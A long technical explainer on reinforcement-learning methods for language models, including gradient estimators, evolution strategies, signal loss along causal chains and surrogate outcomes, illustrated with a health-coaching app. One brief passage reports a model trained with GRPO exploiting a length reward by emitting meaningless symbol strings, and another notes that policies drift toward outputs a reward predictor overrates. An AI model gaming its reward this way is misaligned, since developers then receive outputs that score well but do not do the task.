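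*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu et al., 2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library for training language models on any reward function, and a set of text-generation tasks scored by automatic measures of human preference. Reinforcement learning generally did better than supervised training on these tasks, in both automatic scores and human ratings.

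Fixed text metrics were already becoming less popular as training goals. Metrics based on word overlap give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference, and human judges had hardly noticed the BLEU gains in Google's translation system. For open-ended text, developers replaced these metrics with reward models. Lambert notes that OpenAI was widely known to have used a variant of PPO in this way for ChatGPT. For mathematics and code, developers used automatic checks of the answer, often with GRPO. These changes replaced the source of R and improved the baselines, but the gradient still comes from the same formula.

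### Pathwise gradients

The score-function estimator uses only the value of R. If the developer knows R's formula and can differentiate it, the estimator ignores useful information that a pathwise gradient would use. For example, to draw x from a normal distribution with mean θ, a computer can draw noise ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and set x = θ + ε. Then x is a differentiable function of θ, and the chain rule gives the derivative of R(x) with respect to θ.

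Suppose the reward is x. The expected reward is θ, so the true slope is 1, and the pathwise estimate is 1 for every sample. At θ = 0, the score-function estimate is x², which also averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.4.

With the reward that jumps from 0 to 1, the pathwise estimate is 0 for every sample, although the true slope is 0.399. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp helps only up to a point. A steeper ramp matches the jump more closely, but fewer samples land on it and their derivatives are larger, so the estimate is noisier.

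When the reward is smooth and not too steep, the pathwise gradient usually works better. Mohamed and colleagues compared the methods on a statistical model that classified 569 breast cancer records, and the pathwise gradient was less noisy and converged faster. With five samples per step, the score-function estimator needed a learning rate (the step size α) ten times smaller to avoid diverging. The pathwise method suits outputs such as a steering angle or a drug dose when a simulator built from known equations computes the result.

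### Relaxing a discrete choice

Words are discrete, so a pathwise gradient can't pass directly through them. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that for common discrete distributions, no pathwise formula gives the correct gradient on average for every differentiable reward. Researchers therefore use approximations.

Gumbel–Softmax replaces a random choice between options with a weighted blend of them. It adds random noise to the log-probability of each option and converts the results into weights, such as 0.9 for "walk" and 0.1 for "swim". Picking the option with the largest result would instead give an exact random choice. The temperature setting controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. Lowering it makes the blend more like a real choice and reduces the gradient's bias, but can make the gradient noisier.

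A straight-through estimator computes the reward from a discrete choice but differentiates as if the choice varied smoothly. This works only if the reward has a formula that makes sense between the options, and the estimated gradient depends on that formula. Let z be 1 for reply A and 0 for reply B. The formulas R = z and R = z³ give the same reward for each reply, so the true slope is 0.25 for both. The straight-through estimate averages 0.25 for the first formula and 0.375 for the second, because the formulas differ at values of z that correspond to no reply.

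He and Wu describe newer methods that reduce this bias. ReinMax, from 2023, gives a gradient that is correct on average for any quadratic function. He and Wu's method extends this to polynomials of a chosen degree, and in their experiments it matched or beat tuned alternatives on models with hidden discrete variables.

Relaxations are useful when the discrete choice happens inside a larger network and every later step is differentiable, because a neural network can process a blend of 90% "walk" and 10% "swim". They are much less useful for a coach, since a user can't read such a blend.

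### Learning a stand-in for the score

If nobody knows the formula for R, the developer can train a network to predict R and then differentiate the network. Mohamed and colleagues describe this as a general strategy for unknown functions. In a generative adversarial network, a well-known example, one network creates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Differentiating the second network provides a gradient for improving the first.

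A stand-in predictor can estimate scores accurately and still have the wrong slope. If its error never exceeds 0.01 but rises and falls about once every 0.03 units of x, its slope can be wrong by as much as 2. Training also moves the policy towards outputs that the predictor overrates, which may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. So the developer has to keep collecting real scores for the policy's new outputs and retraining the predictor on them.

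The reward models used for chatbots are also stand-ins, but developers usually don't differentiate them with respect to the text, because text is made of discrete tokens. They use the predicted reward as R in PPO or GRPO instead. This avoids errors in the predictor's slope but not errors in its predictions, and predictions learned from click records have further problems. A stand-in is worth using despite these problems when a real score takes months or is expensive to obtain, because the predictor can score thousands of drafts in the meantime.

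### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies add randomness to the model's parameters instead of its outputs. The developer makes a population of N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores every copy on the same tasks. The update is

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ zᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random direction in which copy i differs from the original, α is the step size, and zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the copy's score is above or below average. The parameters move towards copies that did well and away from copies that did badly.

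*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is the score-function estimator applied to a distribution over parameters. The earlier example with the normal distribution is an evolution strategy with one parameter, if we treat x as a perturbed copy of θ. The method optimises the average score of models near θ, which is smooth even when a single model's score jumps as its parameters change.

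The copies only have to produce outputs, so the computer doesn't need the extra memory that backpropagation takes, and the model can contain non-differentiable parts. But researchers long assumed that randomly searching billions of parameters would take far too many copies. Earlier experiments had used more than a thousand copies of much smaller networks.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made evolution strategies work with a population of only 30. They trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO, with the same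 number of training evaluations. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5%.

Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computing resources that large populations need by restricting the noise in each copy to a compact form. On Countdown, their method outperformed GRPO with the same hardware and time, but they used RWKV, a type of language model that can run many copies at once in limited memory, which favours evolution strategies. On Qwen models, the two methods performed similarly. They also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a comparison model trained by backpropagation, but the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

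Later experiments made evolution strategies' advantage over GRPO look much less certain. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer Qwen model on four tasks, and evolution strategies were more accurate on all four when run for 300 steps. The table shows the Countdown results for models that allow a comparison.

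| Experiment | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.6% | 74.5% |

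GRPO's accuracy with the same Qwen model was 14.8% in one experiment and 56.4% in another, a larger difference than the gap between the two methods in any row. Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings for each model, but Abdi and colleagues used different software and settings. The results show that evolution strategies can train language models of this size, but not that they are generally better than GRPO.

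It is also unclear how much a model forgets when trained with evolution strategies. Abdi and colleagues found that performance on a test of common sense kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, ending about 10% below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in turn, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, though, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

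Evolution strategies changed the parameters 87 to 107 times as much as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in a large model barely affect the task, so the scores don't correct random movement along them, and it accumulates. Ba and colleagues argue that large changes don't necessarily cause forgetting, and blame overfitting to small training sets. In their experiments, models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings. Their explanation is plausible, since both experiments that found forgetting used only 200 training examples per task.

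Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO produced larger gains in the chance that a single answer is correct, while evolution strategies did better on the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers is correct. In the easier of their two settings, models scored worse on both multiple-answer measures after GRPO than before training in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already work, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Having fewer alternatives matters more for a scientist who can test 32 proposals than for a coach that sends one message.

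In all these experiments, a program could score the answers immediately. With real users, scoring 30 copies of a coach on 200 people each would take 6,000 outcomes per step, or 1.8 million over 300 steps. Evolution strategies may still suit systems that have few parameters to adjust or a realistic simulator.

### Limits of the gradient

If every sampled output earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. In GRPO, each reward then equals the group mean, so every output's advantage is zero. If only 1% of the coach's messages lead to a walk, 92% of groups of eight messages will contain no success, and the same share will contain no failure if 99% lead to one. Evolution strategies also make no progress when every copy earns the same score.

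Developers can start from a model trained on good examples, choose situations where it sometimes succeeds, or draw more samples. They can also give partial credit, such as a small reward for opening the calendar, but the model may then learn to earn the partial credit and stop there.

Noise in the gradient estimate is the other practical limit. It falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. That may be practical when a program scores the outputs but highly impractical when each sample takes a week of someone's time. Noise also tends to grow with the length of the output, and every uncertain step between the output and the outcome weakens the signal.

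Even a perfect gradient can optimize the wrong objective. For example, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With little or no KL penalty, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without producing such answers, but this result comes from one task and one model, and the reward is still flawed even if a method is less likely to exploit it.

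### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the output is continuous, whether the score can be differentiated, and how many scores the developer can obtain.

| What the developer has | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A good output for each situation | Imitation with an ordinary smooth loss | Good examples may not lead to the outcome |
| Continuous outputs and a differentiable score | Pathwise gradient | Noise where the score changes steeply |
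| A discrete choice inside a network, followed only by differentiable steps | Gumbel–Softmax or a straight-through method | A biased gradient |
| Text and a score that is cheap to repeat for the same prompt | GRPO | Groups in which every reply scores the same |
| Text and only one outcome per situation | Score-function estimator with a learned baseline, as in PPO | Too few outcomes to overcome the noise |
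| A slow or costly score and many past examples of it | A learned stand-in, checked against new real scores | Training exploits the predictor's mistakes |
| A cheap score for the whole system, but no way to backpropagate through the model | Evolution strategies | Loss of other abilities |

Before an expensive training run, the developer should test the code on a problem with a known answer, as Mohamed and colleagues advise. The normal-distribution example works well for this. Without a baseline, the average of 10,000 score-function estimates at θ = 0 should usually fall between 0.387 and 0.411. If the average is well outside that range, the code probably has a mistake, which would be much harder to find when training on a year of blood-pressure readings.

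## Estimating how much signal survives a long causal chain

The score-function estimator gives the right gradient on average for almost any reward, but averaging out the noise may take more outcomes than a developer can ever collect. Before training anything, the developer can roughly estimate the number needed with simple arithmetic.

### Effects multiply

Suppose the coach sends either a specific message about a walk on Monday or a vague one, which starts a chain of yes-or-no events. In this invented example, sending the specific message instead of the vague one raises the chance that a user makes a plan from 25% to 75%, an effect of 0.5. Making a plan raises the chance of a walk that week from 30% to 70%, an effect of 0.4. Walking that week raises the chance of a habit three months later from 35% to 65%, and a habit raises the chance of controlled blood pressure after a year from 40% to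 60%.

If each event depends only on the one before it, the effects multiply:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012

The first two links show why. With the specific message, 75% of users make a plan and 70% of those walk, while 25% make no plan and 30% of those walk, so 60% walk in total. The same calculation for the vague message gives 40%. The difference of 0.2 is the message's effect on planning (0.5) multiplied by planning's effect on walking (0.4). Further along the chain, 53% of the specific-message group and 47% of the vague-message group form a habit, and 50.6% and 49.4% end the year with controlled blood pressure.

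The choice of message changes the final outcome for only about one user in 83, even though none of these links is weak. For example, a habit that brought blood pressure under control for one person in five would be an excellent treatment.

The numbers in the product must be causal effects. Comparing planners with non-planners would overstate the plan's effect, because planners probably walk more anyway. Someone who makes a plan only because the coach suggested it may also be less likely to keep it than someone who would have made one unprompted. But the message may also work by a second route, such as reminding the user to take her tablets, which would add to the total effect.

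### How many people a trial would need

A common rule of thumb for an A/B test with two equal groups is

n = 16 × variance / effect²

where n is the number of people in each group. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. This requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, and the 16 is roughly 2 × 2.8². A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is near 50%.

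The developer needs about 16 people per group to detect the message's effect on planning, and about 27,800 to detect its effect on blood pressure a year later. Because the rule divides by the square of the effect, a link that halves the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Effects on rare outcomes are even harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 people per group, while detecting the same relative rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 158,000. This is one reason to train on a more common event earlier in the chain, as Meta did when it used clicks instead of purchases to train a model that writes advertisements.

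### Learning meets the same limit

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate as the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. The two-reply policy from the previous section picks each message half the time, with a baseline of 0.5 and a reward of 1 or 0, so every estimate is either 0.25 or −0.25. If the message has an effect of δ on the outcome, the average estimate is 0.25δ, and the standard deviation is very close to 0.25 when δ is small. The ratio for one outcome is therefore about δ.

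Averaging N outcomes multiplies the ratio by √N, so reaching a ratio of 1 takes about 1/δ² outcomes. This comes to 4 outcomes for the first event in the chain (3 without the approximation) and 6,900 for the last. At a ratio of 1, an average over many outcomes still has the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

| Event used as the reward | Wait | Effect of the previous link | Effect of the message | People per group in a trial | Outcomes for a ratio of 1 |
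|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a plan | A day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Walks that week | A week | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 25 |
| Has a habit | Three months | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1,100 | 280 |
| Blood pressure under control | A year | 0.2 | 0.012 | 27,800 | 6,900 |

The same calculation gives the sample size for a trial and for a training run. A trial needs about eight times as many people in total because it requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8 rather than 1, and 2.8² is about 8.

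The developer doesn't have to collect all 6,900 outcomes before each update, because errors partly cancel over many steps, but each step has to be small. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models over longer horizons, gives a formula for the guaranteed improvement from one noisy update. Under this formula, a policy that learns from one outcome at a time can take steps at most δ² times as large as it could without noise. δ² is a quarter for a reward based on planning and about one 7,000th for a reward based on blood pressure.

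*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) proves that, in the hardest cases, any algorithm that gets within ε of the best expected reward needs a number of trials at least proportional to 1/ε². A better algorithm can't remove the square in those cases, but it can reduce the constant in front, which matters a great deal in practice.

The calculation also covers only one choice between two messages. A real coach has to learn many things about many kinds of user, and each requires more outcome data unless lessons from one situation carry over to others.

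Noise is a problem even when a program scores every answer immediately. *GradAlign* (2026) scores mathematics problems by how closely their gradients agree with the gradient from a separate set of problems. Two sets of these scores, each computed from fresh samples, correlated at only 0.30 with 32 samples per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512, whereas a coach gets just one outcome per user for each message.

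### What a weak signal does to the model

Training on a weak signal can make a model worse. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on planning, mathematics, web navigation and other tasks, and sorted the prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt. Where the reward hardly varied, the part of the gradient that came from the task was small, while the part that came from penalties such as the KL term stayed the same size and so dominated the update. The models drifted towards reasoning that looked varied for any one prompt but barely depended on the prompt. Training only on the prompts with the most reward variance raised task performance from 0.17 to 0.38 in one comparison.

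Reward variance is cheap to measure, but a high value can mislead. Wang and colleagues prove that, with G samples, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most

√G × √(reward variance) / (standard deviation of the reward's noise)

The reward variance in this formula includes the noise. For the coach, controlled blood pressure has a variance of 0.25, and nearly all of it comes from things other than the message. The formula therefore allows a ratio of about 1 per outcome, although the true ratio is 0.012. This means a high variance doesn't show that the model can learn much from a reward, even though a low variance is enough to rule that out.

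When the reward varies for reasons unrelated to the model's actions, the updates mostly push the parameters in random directions. Wang and colleagues show that under purely random updates, the parameters' expected squared distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. The model moves further from the original without getting better at the task.

### Later events can't carry more information

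Information theory gives a more general version of the same result. The mutual information between two events, written I(A; B) and measured in bits, is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If A affects Y only through M, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

This is the data-processing inequality. In the coaching example, A is the choice of message, M might be the plan, and Y is the blood pressure. The blood pressure can't carry more information about which message the user received than the plan does.

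If the coach picks the message by tossing a coin, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one it sent. Knowing whether the user made a plan removes 0.19 bits of that uncertainty. Knowing whether she walked removes 0.029 bits, whether she formed a habit 0.0026 bits, and whether her blood pressure is under control 0.0001 bits.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the same quantity to describe how hard a task is to learn. It calls a task information-sparse if actions carry little information on average about the reward that follows, even under the most informative policy.

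No analysis of the final reading can recover information lost along the causal chain. But the developer can reduce the noise by setting the baseline with information from outside the chain, such as the user's age, medication and earlier readings.

The inequality can fail if the message also affects blood pressure other than through the plan. Even where it holds, an early event may still be a poor reward. In the trial of diet notifications by Golbus and colleagues, app use carried plenty of information about the notification but very little about the benefit.

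### Two kinds of delay

Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish a late outcome from a weak signal, which people often describe as the same problem. A farmer who plants the wrong seed finds out months later, but the harvest leaves little doubt about the mistake. A slot machine player sees the result at once but learns nothing from it about when to pull the lever.

They also distinguish two reasons for a delay. Sometimes an action pays off only if the model takes further actions afterwards. Their example is a game where the player must pick up a key and later use it to open a door. Other times the result arrives late, and what the model does in the meantime has little effect on it. The extreme version is a coach that sends one message and then does nothing until the clinic visit.

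#### Many further decisions

The gradient gets noisier as the number of decisions grows. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, explain this using the ordinary score-function estimator. Each token adds a random term to the score function, so the sum spreads out like a random walk as the text gets longer. A single reward at the end multiplies the whole sum, including the terms for tokens that didn't affect the result.

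Suppose that when the health coach sends specific messages every day for a year instead of vague ones, the chance of controlled blood pressure rises by 0.12, with each day contributing equally. If the coach picks one style at random for each user and keeps it all year, it needs about 70 users to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If it picks a style at random every day, the average gradient stays the same but the noise is √365, or about 19, times as large, so it needs about 25,000 users. Keeping one style per user reduces the number of users needed by a factor of 365, but the coach can't learn when to switch styles that way.

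By the same reasoning, 6,900 is an optimistic figure for a model that writes its messages token by token, because each message contains many random choices.

However, length alone is a poor guide to the noise. Li, Xu and colleagues found that responses of the same length differed widely in how much noise they contributed, and longer answers to the same prompt sometimes contributed less. A token the model was almost certain to write has a score function close to zero. By their approximation, a choice between two equally likely tokens contributes about 25 times as much noise on average as a choice where one token has a 99% probability.

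Their method uses this to set a separate baseline at each position in the text. The baseline is an average of the group's rewards, with more weight on responses that have accumulated more noise up to that point. On mathematics problems, training with groups of 4 responses worked about as well as with groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens, or 68% fewer when the model could also run code. The method reduces noise from the model's own choices, but not noise from factors such as a user's job, diet or knee problems.

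How much signal survives also depends on the share of decisions that affect the result, which Pernot and Retault call the decision density. A coding agent may take 50 steps to fix a fault, but only the choice of which file to change may affect the result. The other steps contribute nothing to the average gradient, but they add noise if the algorithm gives every step the same credit, as GRPO does.

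One experiment used a small network in an artificial game to test how credit assignment depends on decision density, the share of steps that affect the outcome. Adding steps with no effect lowered the density. An ideal method that knew the value of each step had 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO-style credit when every step mattered, and 17.4 times when only one step in 51 did. The effect on training was smaller. Compared with a method that used a realistic estimate of each step's value, GRPO-style credit took about twice as many training steps at the low density and about the same number at the high one. The game establishes the mechanism, but nobody has yet measured decision density in real language-model agents, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown.

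#### A long wait

A long wait for the result causes problems, but it doesn't add terms to the gradient estimator. If the coach sends one message and does nothing else, the estimator has the same terms whether the result arrives in a minute or a year.

The most obvious effect of a long delay is that learning takes longer. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably in as few as ten steps. Those steps may take an afternoon if a program checks the answers, but they take ten years if the reward is blood pressure after a year and each step needs a fresh batch of outcomes.

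A longer wait also gives other causes more time to affect the outcome. The desk worker may change jobs, start a new drug or injure her knee, and each adds variance to her final reading. Random assignment keeps such events from biasing a comparison between two messages sent in the same week, but it doesn't protect a comparison between messages sent in spring and autumn, because the weather may have changed how much everyone walks.

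Finally, the model will probably have changed by the time the result arrives, so a message written by last year's model is no longer on-policy data. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that agents trained on Atari games learned well from old data, but language models are so sensitive that tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the text and the software that trains the model on it can make training collapse.

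In principle, the developer can correct for the change by weighting each message by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as PPO does for single tokens. But the ratio for a whole message is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A 50-token message gets a weight of 11.5 if the new model makes each token 5% more likely, and 0.08 if it makes each one 5% less likely. A few messages can then dominate the estimate. Freezing the model until the results arrive avoids this, but users have to use the old version for a year.

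### Ord's argument about bits

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning in general has a shortage of signal, even when automatic checks give instant results. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model can receive per token it processes.

When a model learns to predict text, every token provides a training signal. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, and Ord estimates that each token still supplies about 3 bits late in training, when the model can already guess most of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes a whole solution and receives at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics contest, which works out to less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a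 model writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person more than an hour, which would give less than 1 bit per million tokens.

Even 1 bit is a maximum, which the model receives only if it succeeds half the time. In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the general formula for a success rate of p:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, a pass/fail outcome provides an average of 0.08 bits of information. This is another reason to choose tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, for example by starting with shorter ones.

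Ord's arithmetic is sound, but reinforcement learning has worked much better than the arithmetic seems to imply. One explanation, which Ord himself raises, is that some bits are more useful than others. A single bit recording whether the model solved the problem is more useful than the many, almost useless bits in the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* supports this by noting that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than rewarding those answers, even though fine-tuning provides a training signal at every token. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers a reason: over repeated samples, features that affect the reward accumulate in the gradient, while irrelevant ones cancel out.

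This reply is convincing for mathematics and code, where the result of the check depends almost entirely on what the model wrote. It is much weaker for the coach. Knowing whether a user's blood pressure is under control also provides about 1 bit of information, but only 0.0001 bits of that concern the message. The coach starts from a model that can already write good messages, so it may not have much to learn. But even identifying the best of ten styles takes 3.3 bits, which at 0.0001 bits per user requires at least 32,000 users.

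Another reply is that the reward doesn't have to be pass or fail. *sft v rl* (2025), a researcher's blog post, points out that if every token gets its own reward, the information can grow with the length of the text, so the limit of 1 bit per attempt comes from choosing a pass-or-fail reward. Ord accepts that partial credit may help, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

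Scoring the coach on the reading itself, rather than on whether it falls below the threshold, helps modestly. Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 15 points and half the users fall below the threshold. An effect of 1.2 percentage points on control then corresponds to an average fall of about 0.45 points in the reading. Using the reading cuts the trial from 27,800 people per group to about 17,700. If users' first and last readings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first reading cuts the number to about 9,000. Together, these two changes reduce the trial to about a third of its original size with very little work, but the habit is still a much easier target.

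The third reply concerns how much computing power reinforcement learning needs. In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing power when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the charts had few data points and no numbers on the relevant axis, and that methods have probably improved a good deal since OpenAI made the charts. In one published comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each increase in computing power. The savings in *The Optimal Token Baseline* also suggest that methods have improved.

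Cheaper training makes Ord's figures less worrying for tasks that a program can score, but it doesn't change how many people have to use the coach or how long they take to respond. When a model is trained on real-world outcomes, the number of users and the time available usually limit training before the number of tokens does.

### Checking an outcome before training on it

The following checks take a few days with existing data, or a few weeks with a small pilot.

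1. **Estimate the total effect.** Write down each link between the output and the outcome, and put a number on it from past trials or a pilot. Use a low and a high guess where nobody knows. Multiply them, and add the effects of any separate routes.
2. **Calculate how many outcomes it takes.** Use 16 × variance / effect² for each group in a trial, and 4 × variance / effect² in total as a bare minimum for learning one choice between two options. Then compare the result with the number of users. With 1,000 new users a week, a trial of the coach's effect on walking would recruit enough people in two days. A trial of its effect on blood pressure would take more than a year to recruit and another year to finish.
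3. **Count the rounds of learning.** Divide the time available by the wait for a result. If the answer is one or two, the developer is running an experiment and should design it as one.
4. **Count the random choices behind each outcome.** If the model makes hundreds of them, find out whether it can make one choice per user and keep to it.
5. **Separate signal from noise in the reward.** Collect outcomes for several different outputs in similar situations, and for the same output many times. If the reward varies about as much when the output stays the same, most of the variation is noise.
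6. **Try the largest difference available.** Compare the best messages a human coach can write with deliberately vague ones. If the outcome can't distinguish these, it won't distinguish two drafts from the same model.
7. **Compute the gradient twice.** Split the pilot data at random, estimate the gradient from each half and compare the directions. If they are unrelated, the data are too few or the outcome is too far away.

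If blood pressure fails these checks, the developer can repeat them for the habit, and then for the first week's walks, until an event passes the checks. That event is a candidate for the reward if improving it also improves what comes after.

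## Choosing an early measurement to stand in for a late outcome

Suppose a walking habit at three months passes the developer's checks but blood pressure after a year does not. The developer still has to find out whether messages that help more people form the habit also bring more people's blood pressure under control. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so they look at whether tumours shrink. They call an early stand-in for a late outcome a surrogate.

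### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the action should not change our prediction of the outcome:

P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

Here A is the action, S the surrogate, Y the late outcome and X everything the developer knew about the user beforehand. Suppose two users of the same age and starting blood pressure both have a walking habit at three months, but one received specific messages and the other vague ones. Under Prentice's condition, they have the same chance of controlled blood pressure at the end of the year.

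The condition fails if the messages also affect blood pressure by another route, such as reminding people to take their tablets. It also fails if something the developer didn't record, such as free time, affects both the habit and blood pressure. Choosing the messages at random doesn't prevent this, because people who formed a habit despite vague messages probably had more free time than people who formed one with good messages. Among users with a habit, the type of message is therefore correlated with free time, and so with blood pressure.

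### Building a surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely accounts for the whole effect of an action. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one number:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the average late outcome among past users with the same early measurements and background. A developer builds and uses it in four steps.

1. Collect historical records that contain the early measurements, the background information and the late outcome. They don't have to show which messages people received.
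2. Fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the rest.
3. Run a new experiment that assigns actions at random, and take the same early measurements.
4. Calculate the index for each new user. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the effect on the late outcome. In training, each user's index can serve as the reward.

Suppose the historical records show a 30% chance of controlled blood pressure for users who neither walk nor take their tablets regularly. A walking habit adds 20 percentage points, and taking tablets regularly adds 25. A new coaching style raises the share of users with a walking habit by 6 points but lowers the share who take their tablets regularly by 8. The index falls by 0.8 points (0.20 × 6 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.8), whereas a reward based on walking alone would have favoured this style.

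An index can also reduce the number of people a trial needs. In the earlier trial of a single message, an index based on the habit would cut each group from about 27,800 people to about 1,100, because it excludes all other changes in a user's blood pressure after the third month. This reduction depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the coach | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
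| Randomised action | Chance decides which style a user gets | Keen users get more of the specific messages |
| Full mediation | The style affects blood pressure only through habits and tablets | Some messages make people anxious |
| No hidden common causes | Nothing unrecorded affects both the early measurements and blood pressure | People with more free time walk more and sleep better |
| Stable relation | A habit predicts blood pressure as well in the new data as in the old | Users learn to log walks they didn't take |

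Together, full mediation and the absence of hidden common causes imply Prentice's condition. Athey and colleagues prove that the historical records and the new experiment aren't enough to test the assumptions, because the records lack the action and the experiment lacks the late outcome. Testing them requires data that include both the action and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues had such data for a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside county followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term results aside and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties. With only the first six quarters of data from Riverside, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those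 quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. But an index based on a single quarter predicted a gain of only 1.1 points, so the method fails if the measurements come too early.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of test on nine long trials in development economics. The index tended to underestimate the benefits, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. One likely reason is that the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

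A surrogate index can miss part of the effect of a coach that keeps sending messages. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that the index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the early measurements end. If past users received no coaching after the third month, the index leaves out the effect of the next nine months of messages, whether good or bad. Tran and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how users change from one period to the next under the new treatment, and project those changes forward. This doesn't require full mediation, but it assumes that users will keep changing in the same way.

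### When the surrogate points the wrong way

Suppose an online service wants people to come back next month, and uses clicks as the surrogate. In its records, users who click return with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.4. A new headline style raises the share of users who click from 30% to 40%. The index therefore predicts that returns will rise:

- before: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%
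- after: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

But the headlines are misleading, which puts people off and directly cuts returns by 5 points. The true figure after the change is 43%. The change improved the surrogate, which is correlated with better outcomes, yet the outcome got worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The best-known medical case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs reduced the irregular beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that this evidence led to the approval of a drug that later trials linked to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) made the danger famous. The drugs also harmed the heart in a way that the surrogate, a count of irregular beats, didn't show.

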